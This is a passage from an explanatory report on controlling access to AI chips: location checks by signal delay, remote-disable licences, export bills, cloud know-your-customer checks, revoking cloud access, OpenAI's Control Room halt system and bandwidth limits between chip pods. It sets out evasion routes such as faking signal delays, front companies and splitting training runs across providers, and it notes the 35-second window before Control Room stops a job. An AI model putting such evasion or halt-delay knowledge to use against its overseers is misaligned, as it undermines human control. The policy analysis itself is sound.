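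Sellers can keep some influence through their contracts and their control of future supply. Nvidia now asks neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) for lists of their customers before it allocates chips to them, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre meant to house them runs late. But a buyer can take on new customers after the sale who weren't on its list.

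### Locating a chip by signal delay

A seller could regain some control if it knew where its chips were. One method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. If the whole exchange takes time *t* and light travels at speed *c*, the distance *d* between the server and the chip cannot be more than

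*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, such a reply rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A signal would need at least 17 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return, or about 26 milliseconds through optical fibre, in which light travels at roughly two-thirds of its full speed. The chip signs its reply with a key, so a different computer in Singapore cannot answer on its behalf unless someone has extracted the key.

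A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or nearby on a busy network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an evader can lengthen the delay by sending traffic on a detour. This can hide where a chip is, but it cannot make a distant chip look close.

An evader could use private fibre and fast connections to shorten a chip's reply time and fool a verifier that assumes ordinary internet speeds. Suppose the verifier assumes that signals cover 100 kilometres per millisecond, because local traffic takes indirect routes. A 10-millisecond round trip would seem to put the chip within 500 kilometres, but over a straight private fibre the same reply could come from 1,000 kilometres away. Assuming the speed of light avoids this error, because no signal can travel faster. But it also widens the limit to 1,500 kilometres, so the verifier needs more servers close to where the chips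 should be.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Light travels that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so even a tiny delay inside a machine or network affects the result. That is often accurate enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

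The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that it would cost less than $1 million to develop the software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Developers have already built a basic version for Nvidia's H100. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it cannot detect diversion during shipping. An evader could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements. A location check alone does not stop anyone from using a chip, so someone has to act on the result, for example by sending inspectors or refusing the buyer's next order.

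### Chip-level licences and remote disabling

A chip could instead require permission to keep working. In one design Ansari describes, thousands of small security circuits across the chip each control a piece of its essential logic. Each circuit has an allowance that falls as the chip works, and a digitally signed licence renews it. If the allowance runs out, the circuit shuts off its piece of logic and the chip stops working properly. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, the design would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

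A milder version would slow a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. In either version, the licensing authority could disable a chip remotely by refusing to renew its licence. This would make a sale more like a rental, because the authority could change its mind after delivery. It could also tie renewal to a location check, so that a chip would stop working unless the check confirmed it was in a permitted country.

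Nobody has yet built such a system to the required standard. The chip's holder can try to alter it, and a state could devote large resources to doing so. Ansari considers software location checks feasible in the near term, but says hardware off-switches still need research and development. He cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. Chips already sold would not contain the new circuits, so their holders could keep using them without a licence.

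Ansari regards the main objection to remote disabling as political. A country that buys chips with this feature would give a foreign authority the power to shut down its data centres in a dispute, and many governments would probably refuse. Researchers have proposed requiring several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but they have not worked out the details. Requiring agreement would also make disabling slower, and a government that expected to be a target might still prefer less capable chips that nobody else could switch off.

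### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's position

Congress has focused on tracking chips. Eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. As drafted, the bill would allow tracking by inspections, company statements or location signals (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The checks could therefore be much weaker than the signal-delay method.

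By early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. One of the two other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It also covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The other would restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

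The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. The working H100 prototype is evidence that tracking can be done, but it does not show how well tracking would work on millions of chips whose holders might try to defeat it.

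Nvidia's public position has moved towards tracking chips. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling its AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. A few days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool combines data from the servers with signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

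Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the millions in use. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. It applies to foreign neoclouds, so a smuggler could still buy through a company that claims to be in another business. Nvidia says it will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Its announcement does not mention any way to disable a chip remotely.

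Foster wants to go beyond tracking. In May 2025 he told Reuters he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. In November 2026 he said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and could not connect until someone had verified it.

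## Cloud rental: where a provider can grant, limit or refuse access

A company that rents out its chips can cut off a customer at any time. Knowing whom to refuse is harder, because a provider learns about its customers gradually and sometimes never learns who is using the chips.

### One rental from application to termination

Suppose a start-up wants 256 H100s for 90 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per chip-hour, this would cost about $1.5 million.

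The start-up first opens an account online. The provider's software can reject the application within seconds, but it has little information for judging the applicant. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) lists what providers typically collect, including names, billing addresses, card details, and the location, language and type of the user's device. Customers can falsify much of this. A mistaken refusal is easy to reverse, since the start-up can send more documents. A dishonest applicant who is refused can also try again under another name.

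Before accepting a $1.5 million order, the provider will want to know that the start-up can pay. Its finance staff may ask for company documents, a credit check or a deposit, which can take days. The start-up's bank can also stop the purchase by declining the payment. A successful payment doesn't show who will use the chips. Egan and Heim (2023) noted in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that American cloud companies had no duty to actively verify a customer's identity before providing advanced AI compute.

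Large orders go to a sales team. In 2023 Heim and Egan wrote that access to more than 512 AI chips usually required negotiation, and a smaller customer that wants a reserved cluster may have to negotiate too. The sales staff learn how many chips the customer wants, how the network should connect them, and roughly what the project is. Either side can withdraw until they sign a contract. After that, a provider that fails to deliver is in breach unless the contract allows it to refuse. A careful provider therefore reserves the right to suspend, for example, a customer that appears on a sanctions list, and forbids subletting without its consent.

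The provider next raises the account's quota to 256 chips. It can lower the quota again in minutes, but this normally blocks new machines without stopping running ones. Scheduling software then assigns particular servers to the start-up. If none are free, the start-up has to wait even though the sales team has approved it.

Once the servers are ready, the provider issues credentials, the passwords or digital keys that let the start-up log in. The start-up's administrator can create more logins for its staff, so the start-up also decides who gets access. The provider can see which account is active but may not know who is using it. It can revoke or restore the credentials within minutes, but it may also need to stop the machines to end a job that is already running.

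During the rental, the provider counts chips and hours for billing. It can compare this count with the project the start-up described, but it does not normally look at the customer's code or data. If something seems wrong, it can reduce the number of chips, stop a single job, or suspend the account while keeping the customer's files. Suspension takes effect within minutes and is easy to lift, but a wrongly suspended customer loses any work done since its last save and computing time worth about $17,000 a day.

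Termination is harder to undo, because the provider gives the chips to someone else and eventually deletes the files. In a shortage, the start-up may wait months for replacements. Declining to renew on day 90 is gentler, because the start-up has received everything it paid for and the provider usually needs no reason. By then the provider knows more than it did at the start, but the start-up has already finished 90 days of computing.

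### Four ways to get access

The type of rental affects both what the holder of the chips knows and how selectively it can refuse.

| Type of access | Who admits the user | What the chips' holder knows | How access can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On-demand machines** | The provider's software, often within minutes | Account and payment details, and hours used | The provider closes the account, but the user may open another |
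| **Dedicated cluster on a multi-year contract** | The provider's sales, legal and engineering staff, over weeks or months | The customer's business, the cluster's design and the project in outline | The provider can act quickly but may lose a large contract |
| **Capacity bought through a reseller** | The reseller | The reseller's identity, and the user's if the reseller passes it on | The reseller removes the user, or the provider cuts off the reseller |
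| **A model behind a paid interface** | The model's developer or a cloud platform | Sometimes only the developer's identity | The developer or platform refuses a request or closes the account |

Providers know the most about customers with dedicated clusters, which are often designed for a single customer, but they also have the most to lose by refusing these customers. At $2.35 per chip-hour, the one-year contract price from March 2026, 24,000 H100s would bring in about $1.5 billion over three years. A provider that ended such a contract early would have to find a new customer for the whole cluster, and might owe damages. Closing an on-demand account costs a provider almost nothing, but the provider knows much less about the customer.

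A reseller buys capacity from a provider and sells it under its own name. If the reseller gives each customer a separate account on the provider's system, the provider can cut off one customer without affecting the rest. If the customers all share the reseller's account, the provider may have to either cut off everyone or ask the reseller to remove the customer and trust it to remove the right one.

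A developer that sells access to its model through a paid interface can refuse more selectively than a company that rents out whole machines, because it can read requests, if its terms allow this, and decline a single one. But it has many more customers to check. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that training customers are usually large, identifiable companies that commit to long jobs, whereas requests to a model are small, numerous and often generated by software.

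The American developer Anthropic did not allow customers or end users in China. According to XM's *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud*, a state-backed Chinese centre for chip-design software reported in April 2024 that it had spent 600,000 yuan (about $84,000) on an overseas Amazon account to reach Anthropic's Claude 3. Amazon and Anthropic could both have closed the account if they had known who was behind it.

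### Securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer

Heim and colleagues argue that providers can act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, and they divide the work into four roles:

- A **securer** protects the models and data on its machines from theft and sabotage.
- A **record keeper** stores information about its customers and how much compute they use.
- A **verifier** actively checks who customers are and whether their activity matches what they have declared.
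- An **enforcer** limits or ends access for customers that break the rules.

A provider can perform one role without the others. It might discover a violation and leave the penalty to the government, or close an account because of police intelligence that it could not have gathered itself. It can also keep records without routinely reporting them, and release them only when it receives a warrant.

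Heim and colleagues consider record keeping and account closure highly feasible because providers already do both. They think identity checks are likely to be feasible if the process is rigorous and covers only large customers. They are less confident about security, because a good provider's defences, combined with a careful customer's, will probably stop opportunistic attackers but not a well-resourced state. A provider cannot currently block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

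Governments already give similar duties to other industries. Airlines must keep security plans and passenger records, verify identities, and deny boarding in certain cases. Banks must identify their customers, keep records, and act against illicit transfers. These examples suggest that private companies can check customers and refuse service on a government's behalf. The burden could be lighter for compute, because far fewer companies can host the largest AI projects than can hold a bank account.

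Cloud providers can see less of what their customers are doing than airlines and banks can, which weakens the comparison. An airline can check a passport against the person holding it and scan that person's luggage for weapons. A cloud provider deals with an account that hundreds of people may use, and it has promised not to inspect the account's contents. A bank sees the amount and destination of each transfer, which is much of what investigators need, while a cloud provider sees how much computing a customer does but not what it produces. The provider's records are therefore more useful for finding an unusually large project than a small dangerous one.

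Providers may also have a conflict of interest. Google trains models on its own chips, and Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, which rents chips from it. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's internal use, so that it could not avoid them by claiming to have no customer. But the company would be checking itself, so an outside inspector would have to verify its records.

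Banking also shows that legal duties may have little effect until someone enforces them. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. The banking system now has specialised regulators, international standards and a network of 166 national intelligence units that exchange information. Cloud computing has no equivalent system and no agreed definition of a suspicious computing job.

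### Finding the owner behind the account

Egan and Heim would require a full know-your-customer check for large amounts of AI compute. The provider would collect the company's proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number, and check them against government registers. It would also ask for the purpose of the project. If the customer planned to sublet the chips, the provider would investigate the people who would use them.

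The check also covers beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Egan and Heim take their definition from American financial rules, under which a beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25% of a company, directly or indirectly, or exercises substantial control over it. Suppose a holding company owns 60% of a start-up, and one investor owns half of the holding company. The investor's indirect share of the start-up is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, so the provider has to identify that person. If five investors each own 20% of the start-up, none meets the ownership test, but the provider still has to find out whether any of them exercises substantial control.

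A company can have a different nationality from its beneficial owners, so a customer's nationality can depend on the test used. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the test in the American rule of November 2026 depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company would count as Chinese under that test, even if no single person owned 25% of the parent.

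Avellar and Grunewald describe how chip sellers could make such checks more thorough in high-risk cases, and a cloud provider could do much the same. The seller would check the customer and its owners against several government lists, including the Entity List of organisations that need special licences to receive American technology. Commercial software can search company filings for hidden connections, but its results depend on the quality of its data. An outside auditor could then review a sample of the checks. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a sophisticated buyer may still create or acquire a front company whose business would plausibly need a lot of computing.

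A check at the start of a rental also goes out of date. Egan and Heim want providers to keep looking for changes, such as when a customer buys far more compute than its project should need, or seems to be training a new model after saying it would serve a finished one. The provider can then ask for an explanation, as a bank does with an unusual transfer.

### Warnings at 50% and 80%

Checking every customer this thoroughly would be expensive, so Egan and Heim would start only at a high level of use. In their later submission to the Commerce Department, they supported a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, so the provider can begin the check before the customer reaches it. If the customer reached the threshold without passing the check, the provider would end the customer's access.

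For example, an H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 20,000 of them can perform at most 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> a day. A customer using all 20,000 would trigger the first warning on day 29 and the second on day 47, and would reach the threshold on day 58. The provider would have about four weeks after the first warning to complete the check. It would probably already know about such a large customer from the contract negotiations.

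A total based on peak speed overstates the compute used to train any single model, because real workloads run more slowly and developers also run experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer may use two to four times as much compute in total as in the final training run. A customer could therefore reach the threshold without using that much to train any one model. This is acceptable if reaching the threshold only triggers an identity check, but it would be a poor reason to cut off a customer that had already passed one.

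The start-up with 256 H100s would never receive a warning, because even at full speed for 90 days, its chips could perform about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 2% of the threshold.

### How Shenzhen University reached restricted chips

*Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, August 2024) reported a case that a threshold of this kind would have missed. Shenzhen University had paid 200,000 yuan ($27,996) for an Amazon account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. The United States had banned exports of both chips to China. The university got the account through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. A public tender document from March 2024 recorded the purchase but did not specify the project.

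The purchase was apparently lawful. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Those regulations covered the movement of goods, software and technology, and no chip crossed a border. Amazon told the reporters that it complied with all applicable American laws.

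Amazon held the chips throughout and could have closed the account at any time, so the case is consistent with the claim that possessors can exclude users. But Amazon had no legal duty to refuse the university, and its direct customer was an intermediary. The public record does not show whether Amazon knew who the end user was. Amazon could in principle have found out without looking at any code, since the reporters found the tender in a public database.

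The amount of compute was tiny by the standards of AI development. At $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan assumed for an H100 in late 2023, the university's money would have bought about 5,600 chip-hours, or less than four days on 64 chips. If the chips reached 40% of their peak speed, they would have performed about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

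Whether this is a failure depends on the policy's aim. Egan and Heim argue that a Chinese organisation's use of a few advanced chips does not in itself raise strategic concerns, because it gives little advantage over the computing power China already has. On that view, a scheme for large customers can reasonably leave out the university. If the aim is to keep certain organisations off American chips altogether, even a $28,000 purchase matters, and the provider has to identify its small customers too.

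Baptista and her colleagues reviewed more than 50 tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon's cloud and accessed it through Chinese intermediaries. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud from another local company.

An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China made the largest request, for 500 servers with eight A100s each. A Chinese computing centre won the contract, but the reporters could not determine whose cloud it used. Running at full speed for a year, those 4,000 chips could perform only about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a provider following Egan and Heim's scheme would not have received its first warning. Checking the Entity List would not have stopped the deal either, because the United States added the university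 in May 2024, two months after the tender.

### The unfinished American identity rule

The United States began trying to make cloud companies identify foreign customers before the AI boom. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write such a rule in response to foreign cyberattacks. The department asked for public comments that September but did not propose a rule (Mayer Brown, 2024). In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI revived the plan. It told the department to require foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify their users, and American providers to report foreign customers who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

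The Commerce Department published a draft rule on 29 January 2024. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, each American provider would have to maintain a written, risk-based programme for identifying customers. Mondaq adds that providers and their foreign resellers would have one year after the final rule to set up these programmes. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) reports that the draft would also let the commerce secretary exempt some companies, and impose prohibitions or conditions on customers from certain countries.

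The draft rule applies to infrastructure as a service, the rental of basic computing resources, so it covers far more than AI chips. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes a definition that includes free trials and any service on which customers can run software "that is not predefined". This definition covers renting a server, but probably not just sending questions to a ready-made model. Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned technology companies in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the rule could be burdensome and would reach services such as those that translate website names into network addresses.

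Heim and colleagues report criticism that checking all foreign customers would do little to stop cyberattacks and would harm privacy and American competitiveness. They would check only large users of AI compute, including domestic ones, because an American developer can also create a dangerous model. The draft's focus on foreigners also has a practical problem, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

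Under the draft, Amazon would have had to identify Yunda. If Yunda counted as a reseller, Amazon would also have had to ensure that Yunda identified the university. These requirements would have created a record of who was using the chips, but would not by themselves have made the rental illegal. The secretary's power to restrict foreign customers was aimed at cyberattacks.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, still described the rule as proposed but not enacted in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports and the reseller provisions. The plan to identify foreign customers began with a separate 2021 order.

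Export licences have since made some identity checks compulsory. The January 2026 rule on sales of chips such as the H200 to China requires the final recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Under the November 2026 rule, data centres abroad may need a licence if they serve Chinese companies on a large scale, which gives them another reason to check customers' identities. Neither rule requires every American cloud provider to identify all its customers.

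### Splitting purchases among providers

A customer that wants to avoid a check can divide its purchases among providers so that none sees the total. Some people do the same with cash at American banks, which must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. They split larger sums among several accounts or days, a crime known as structuring.

Structuring, or splitting work across providers, is easiest when the parts can run independently. A company can serve copies of one model from several providers, or run separate experiments on each, with little loss of efficiency. A single large training run is harder to divide because its chips have to exchange results constantly over a fast network. Heim and Egan calculated that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 48,000 H100s for 60 days, assuming the chips reached 40% of their peak speed, and would cost at least $350 million.

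A developer could still split the run among six providers, training for ten days on one provider's cluster, then saving the partly trained model and continuing on the next. Each provider would count at most about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations from the chip-hours, just under the 50% warning. But the developer would have to find six providers that could each spare 48,000 connected chips for ten days, and negotiate a deal with each. A rule based on cluster size as well as total use would catch the run at the first provider.

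Heim and Egan propose shared records of customers approaching the threshold, to catch cases that a single provider could not recognise. Two providers could compare their lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names on both lists. They would then add up each matching customer's use. The method works only if the customer has the same name on both lists. If the developer uses a different subsidiary for each purchase, the providers have to compare beneficial owners, and the result depends on how well each provider has checked ownership.

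Sharing customer information creates legal and privacy risks. Competing providers that exchange it may break antitrust law, because they could use it to coordinate prices or divide up the market. Egan and Heim note that American authorities have said well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise this concern, and the two want similar guidance for compute. Sending the information only to the government would reduce the risk of collusion, but would give officials a list of who is developing advanced AI. Heim and colleagues point out that data protection law restricts information about companies less than information about individuals. But checks on a company's beneficial owners collect people's home addresses, dates of birth and identity numbers, which could be exposed if someone stole or misused the shared records.

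The cost of customer checks for small providers depends mainly on the threshold. Financial companies in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, according to Egan and Heim. They expect compute checks to cost much less, because only a few companies train models near the threshold, and those companies mostly rent from large providers. That reasoning would fail if a government lowered the threshold far enough to cover purchases like Shenzhen University's, because thousands of ordinary customers would then need checks. If the staff and software cost $500,000 a year, a provider with $10 million in revenue would spend 5% of it on compliance, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.005%. Exempting small providers would spare them the expense, but customers could then use them to evade the checks.

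Shared records therefore make the most sense for very large projects, where there are few names to compare and providers can check each customer thoroughly. For smaller purchases, Heim and Egan suggest that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much compute providers sell to each region, without naming customers. A sudden rise in small Chinese purchases might reveal structuring. Purchases through a Chinese intermediary such as Yunda would appear in the Chinese total, but purchases through a front company in Singapore would not.

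## Network-level access control: who can send work to a chip

A cloud provider can refuse a customer by blocking the customer's instructions at any of the several systems they pass through on the way to a chip. Any such block stops new instructions, and one close to the chip can also stop work that is already running.

### From a laptop to a rented chip

Suppose the start-up with 256 H100s rents them from Amazon Web Services (AWS) as 32 servers with eight chips each. An engineer at the start-up wants to start training a model.

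The engineer first logs in, and Amazon's identity system checks the password or key and looks up the engineer's permissions, which might allow starting a server but not deleting files. The system can refuse a person, an action or a whole account. If the login succeeds, the engineer's software receives temporary credentials, which it attaches to every later request. According to AWS, these last an hour by default, but the start-up can extend them up to 12 hours.

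The request to start the servers then goes to the control plane, the provider's management system, which assigns machines to customers and sends the commands to start and stop them. It can reject a request, for example if the account has reached its quota.

Once the servers are running, the engineer connects to them over a virtual network, a private network that the provider creates in software on cables shared by many customers. A firewall controls which connections can enter the virtual network. Amazon's firewall rejects all incoming connections until the customer allows some, according to an AWS security paper that ibwpang reposted as *9.3 Overview of Security Processes*. A provider can also use the virtual network to isolate a server, which keeps running but cannot exchange data with anything else.

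Inside each server, special hardware separates the customer's programs from the provider's systems. In Amazon's version, described in AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, customers' programs run on the server's main board, while separate cards with their own processors handle network and storage traffic. One of these cards, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and the control plane. It accepts a command only if the sender proves its identity and has permission to give that command.

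A small program called a hypervisor can split the server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, and assign GPUs to them. A customer whose virtual machine has one GPU cannot send work to the other seven. Customers can also rent a whole "bare metal" server with no hypervisor, but the Nitro Controller can still stop or reset it through chips connected to the server's main board, as AWS's *Passive communications design* explains. Amazon can therefore shut down the server even when the customer has full control of its software.

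Finally, the training program has to spread its work across all 32 servers, which it does over the cluster's internal network. The provider can configure the network's switches so that the start-up's servers can reach one another but not anyone else's.

### Revoking access

Removing even one employee's access takes several steps. The start-up's administrator can end the employee's login session, but AWS warns that this does not end sessions already open under temporary credentials. To close those, the administrator adds a rule that rejects the old credentials. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* says the rule also rejects credentials issued in the next 30 seconds or so, because it takes time to reach all of Amazon's systems. An employee who logs in after that gets new working credentials, so the administrator must also disable the employee's account. AWS's *Revoke user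 access* recommends keeping a blocking rule in place for at least 12 hours, because credentials that have not yet expired could otherwise start working again.

If the provider suspends the start-up's whole account, as the contract may allow, it also has to deal with running programs, since a training run can continue for weeks with nobody logged in. The effect depends on where the provider intervenes:

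| Provider's action | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Revoke credentials** | New commands from those logins | Programs already running |
| **Close network connections** | Traffic between the customer and the server | Training on data stored in the cluster |
| **Stop the virtual machine** | The customer's computation | Other customers' work on the same server |
| **Cut the server's power** | All computation on the server | Work on other servers |

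In a normal shutdown, the hypervisor sends the virtual machine the equivalent of a power-button press so that its software can close properly. Files on the server's own disks are lost, but files on separate network storage survive if the customer has chosen to keep them, according to AWS's *How instance termination works*. The start-up could therefore recover a partly trained model saved there if it regained access to its account.

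The provider also has to erase the previous customer's data before it gives the server to another customer. AWS resets every block of the local disks. On Amazon's rented virtual desktops, the hypervisor also zeroes the previous customer's memory, according to AWS's *Isolation on physical hosts*. GPU memory needs to be erased too, since it may still contain the model's weights.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

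OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system for stopping the company's own research jobs. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) explains how the system works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). When monitoring software finds a problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software consults a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

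A model that produces 50 tokens a second could write another 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds. This matters little if the model is answering a test question, but an agent connected to the internet could do some damage in that time. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice the problem and decide to act.

If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again. Amazon's servers, by contrast, keep running until they receive an order to stop. OpenAI's approach is safer for containing a dangerous model, but a cloud provider that adopted it would risk stopping every customer's work because of one fault.

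OpenAI rents most of its chips, so Control Room is partly a way for a renter to stop work on chips that other companies hold. OpenAI can do this because it controls the software that runs its models. A provider that rents out whole servers does not control its customers' software, so it would normally have to stop the machine. Control Room's check applies only when a job requests output from a model, so stopping a program that used the chips without making such requests would require a different method.

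### Disconnecting the network or the power

If the software controls fail, the provider can still unplug the server. This doesn't interrupt other customers if the start-up rents all eight chips in each of its 32 servers. But if eight customers each rent one chip in the same server, unplugging it to remove one of them also stops the other seven, who lose any unsaved work. Unplugging a server also turns off Amazon's separate control cards, because they share its power supply.

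Disconnecting the outside network can harm the wrong customers, because a company that answers users' requests goes offline immediately, while a training run may continue for days. To stop the training, the provider has to disconnect the links between its servers or cut the power.

The physical switch is therefore mainly a last resort, useful because it works even if the management system has broken down or an intruder has taken it over.

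### What a valid login does not prove

An identity system checks a password or key, not the person using it, so it also admits someone who got the key from an employee or stole it. Requiring a second device at login makes theft harder, but a willing customer can hand over the device too. An internet address doesn't reliably show where a user is, because someone in Shenzhen can connect through a server in Singapore.

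Encryption also limits what a provider can learn from a customer's traffic. If the customer's computer and the rented server encrypt everything they send each other, the provider can still measure the traffic and cut the connection, but it cannot read the contents.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data that is stored or moving across a network, but a program normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing also protects data while a program is using it, including from the provider that runs the machine. In its strictest form, the processor encrypts memory with a key that the provider cannot read.

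Amazon relies on both memory encryption and the design of its servers. According to AWS, no person or system can log in to the servers that run customers' machines or read those machines' memory. Staff who maintain a server can use only a fixed set of administrative commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. AWSInsider (2024) reported that the same restriction applies to servers with GPUs and to those with Amazon's own AI chips.

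Amazon can therefore stop a customer's machine without being able to look inside it, which supports Sastry and colleagues' claim that whoever holds a chip can exclude others from it. But restricting particular uses is harder without that access, because the provider has to rely on what the customer tells it or on outside signs such as power draw.

Customers still have to trust Amazon to some extent, since it designs the control cards and signs their software updates. It could in principle write an update that gave its staff access to customers' data. According to AWS (2026), the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and supported Amazon's claims. Amazon's service terms also limit its staff's access. These are good reasons to believe that Amazon cannot currently read its customers' data, but they do not rule out a later change to the system.

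Confidential computing could also let a provider check which software a customer's machine has started without seeing the customer's data. The machine produces cryptographic proof of that software, a process called attestation. AWS lets customers show this proof to anyone. A provider could require the proof and admit only machines that run approved programs. This would work best for narrow programs, such as one that only runs a particular finished model. A provider would learn little from proof that a machine runs a general training program, because the same program can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

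### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

All these controls leave the final decision to the data centre's operator. Under an international agreement to limit AI training, other countries might want to restrict the operator as well, so researchers have proposed network equipment that outside inspectors could check.

Large training runs need fast connections among thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes limiting those connections by dividing a cluster into pods, small groups of chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Pods of about a hundred chips might be small enough to prevent large training runs. A physical switch would allow a pod either a normal outside connection of, say, 400 gigabits per second or a slow one of 1 megabit per second. Operators could add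 the equipment to existing clusters, and inspectors could check the switches and cables with cameras without learning what the chips were computing.

Suppose two pods are training a model with 70 billion weights and need to exchange a two-byte update for each weight, or 140 gigabytes. This takes about 3 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and about 13 days at 1 megabit per second.

But such a tight limit would also slow inference. If each of a hundred chips produces 2,000 tokens a second, and each token takes up 200 bytes once packaged for the user, the pod needs to send 320 megabits per second, though more compact packaging would reduce this. At 320 megabits per second, the pods could exchange their 140-gigabyte update in about an hour. That is far too slow for ordinary training, in which chips exchange results at least every few seconds, but it might be fast enough for newer methods in which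 each group of chips trains separately for many steps before the groups combine their results. Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to rules based on compute. A limit that lets a busy chatbot run may therefore also let a developer train a model with these methods.

The evidence that slow connections obstruct training comes mostly from models of networks. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) compares a data centre of 8,000 racks with groups of 8,000 satellites, for training a model with a trillion weights. The slower connections between satellites reduce the calculated training speed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. However, the calculation does not account for developers adapting their training methods to get round a limit.

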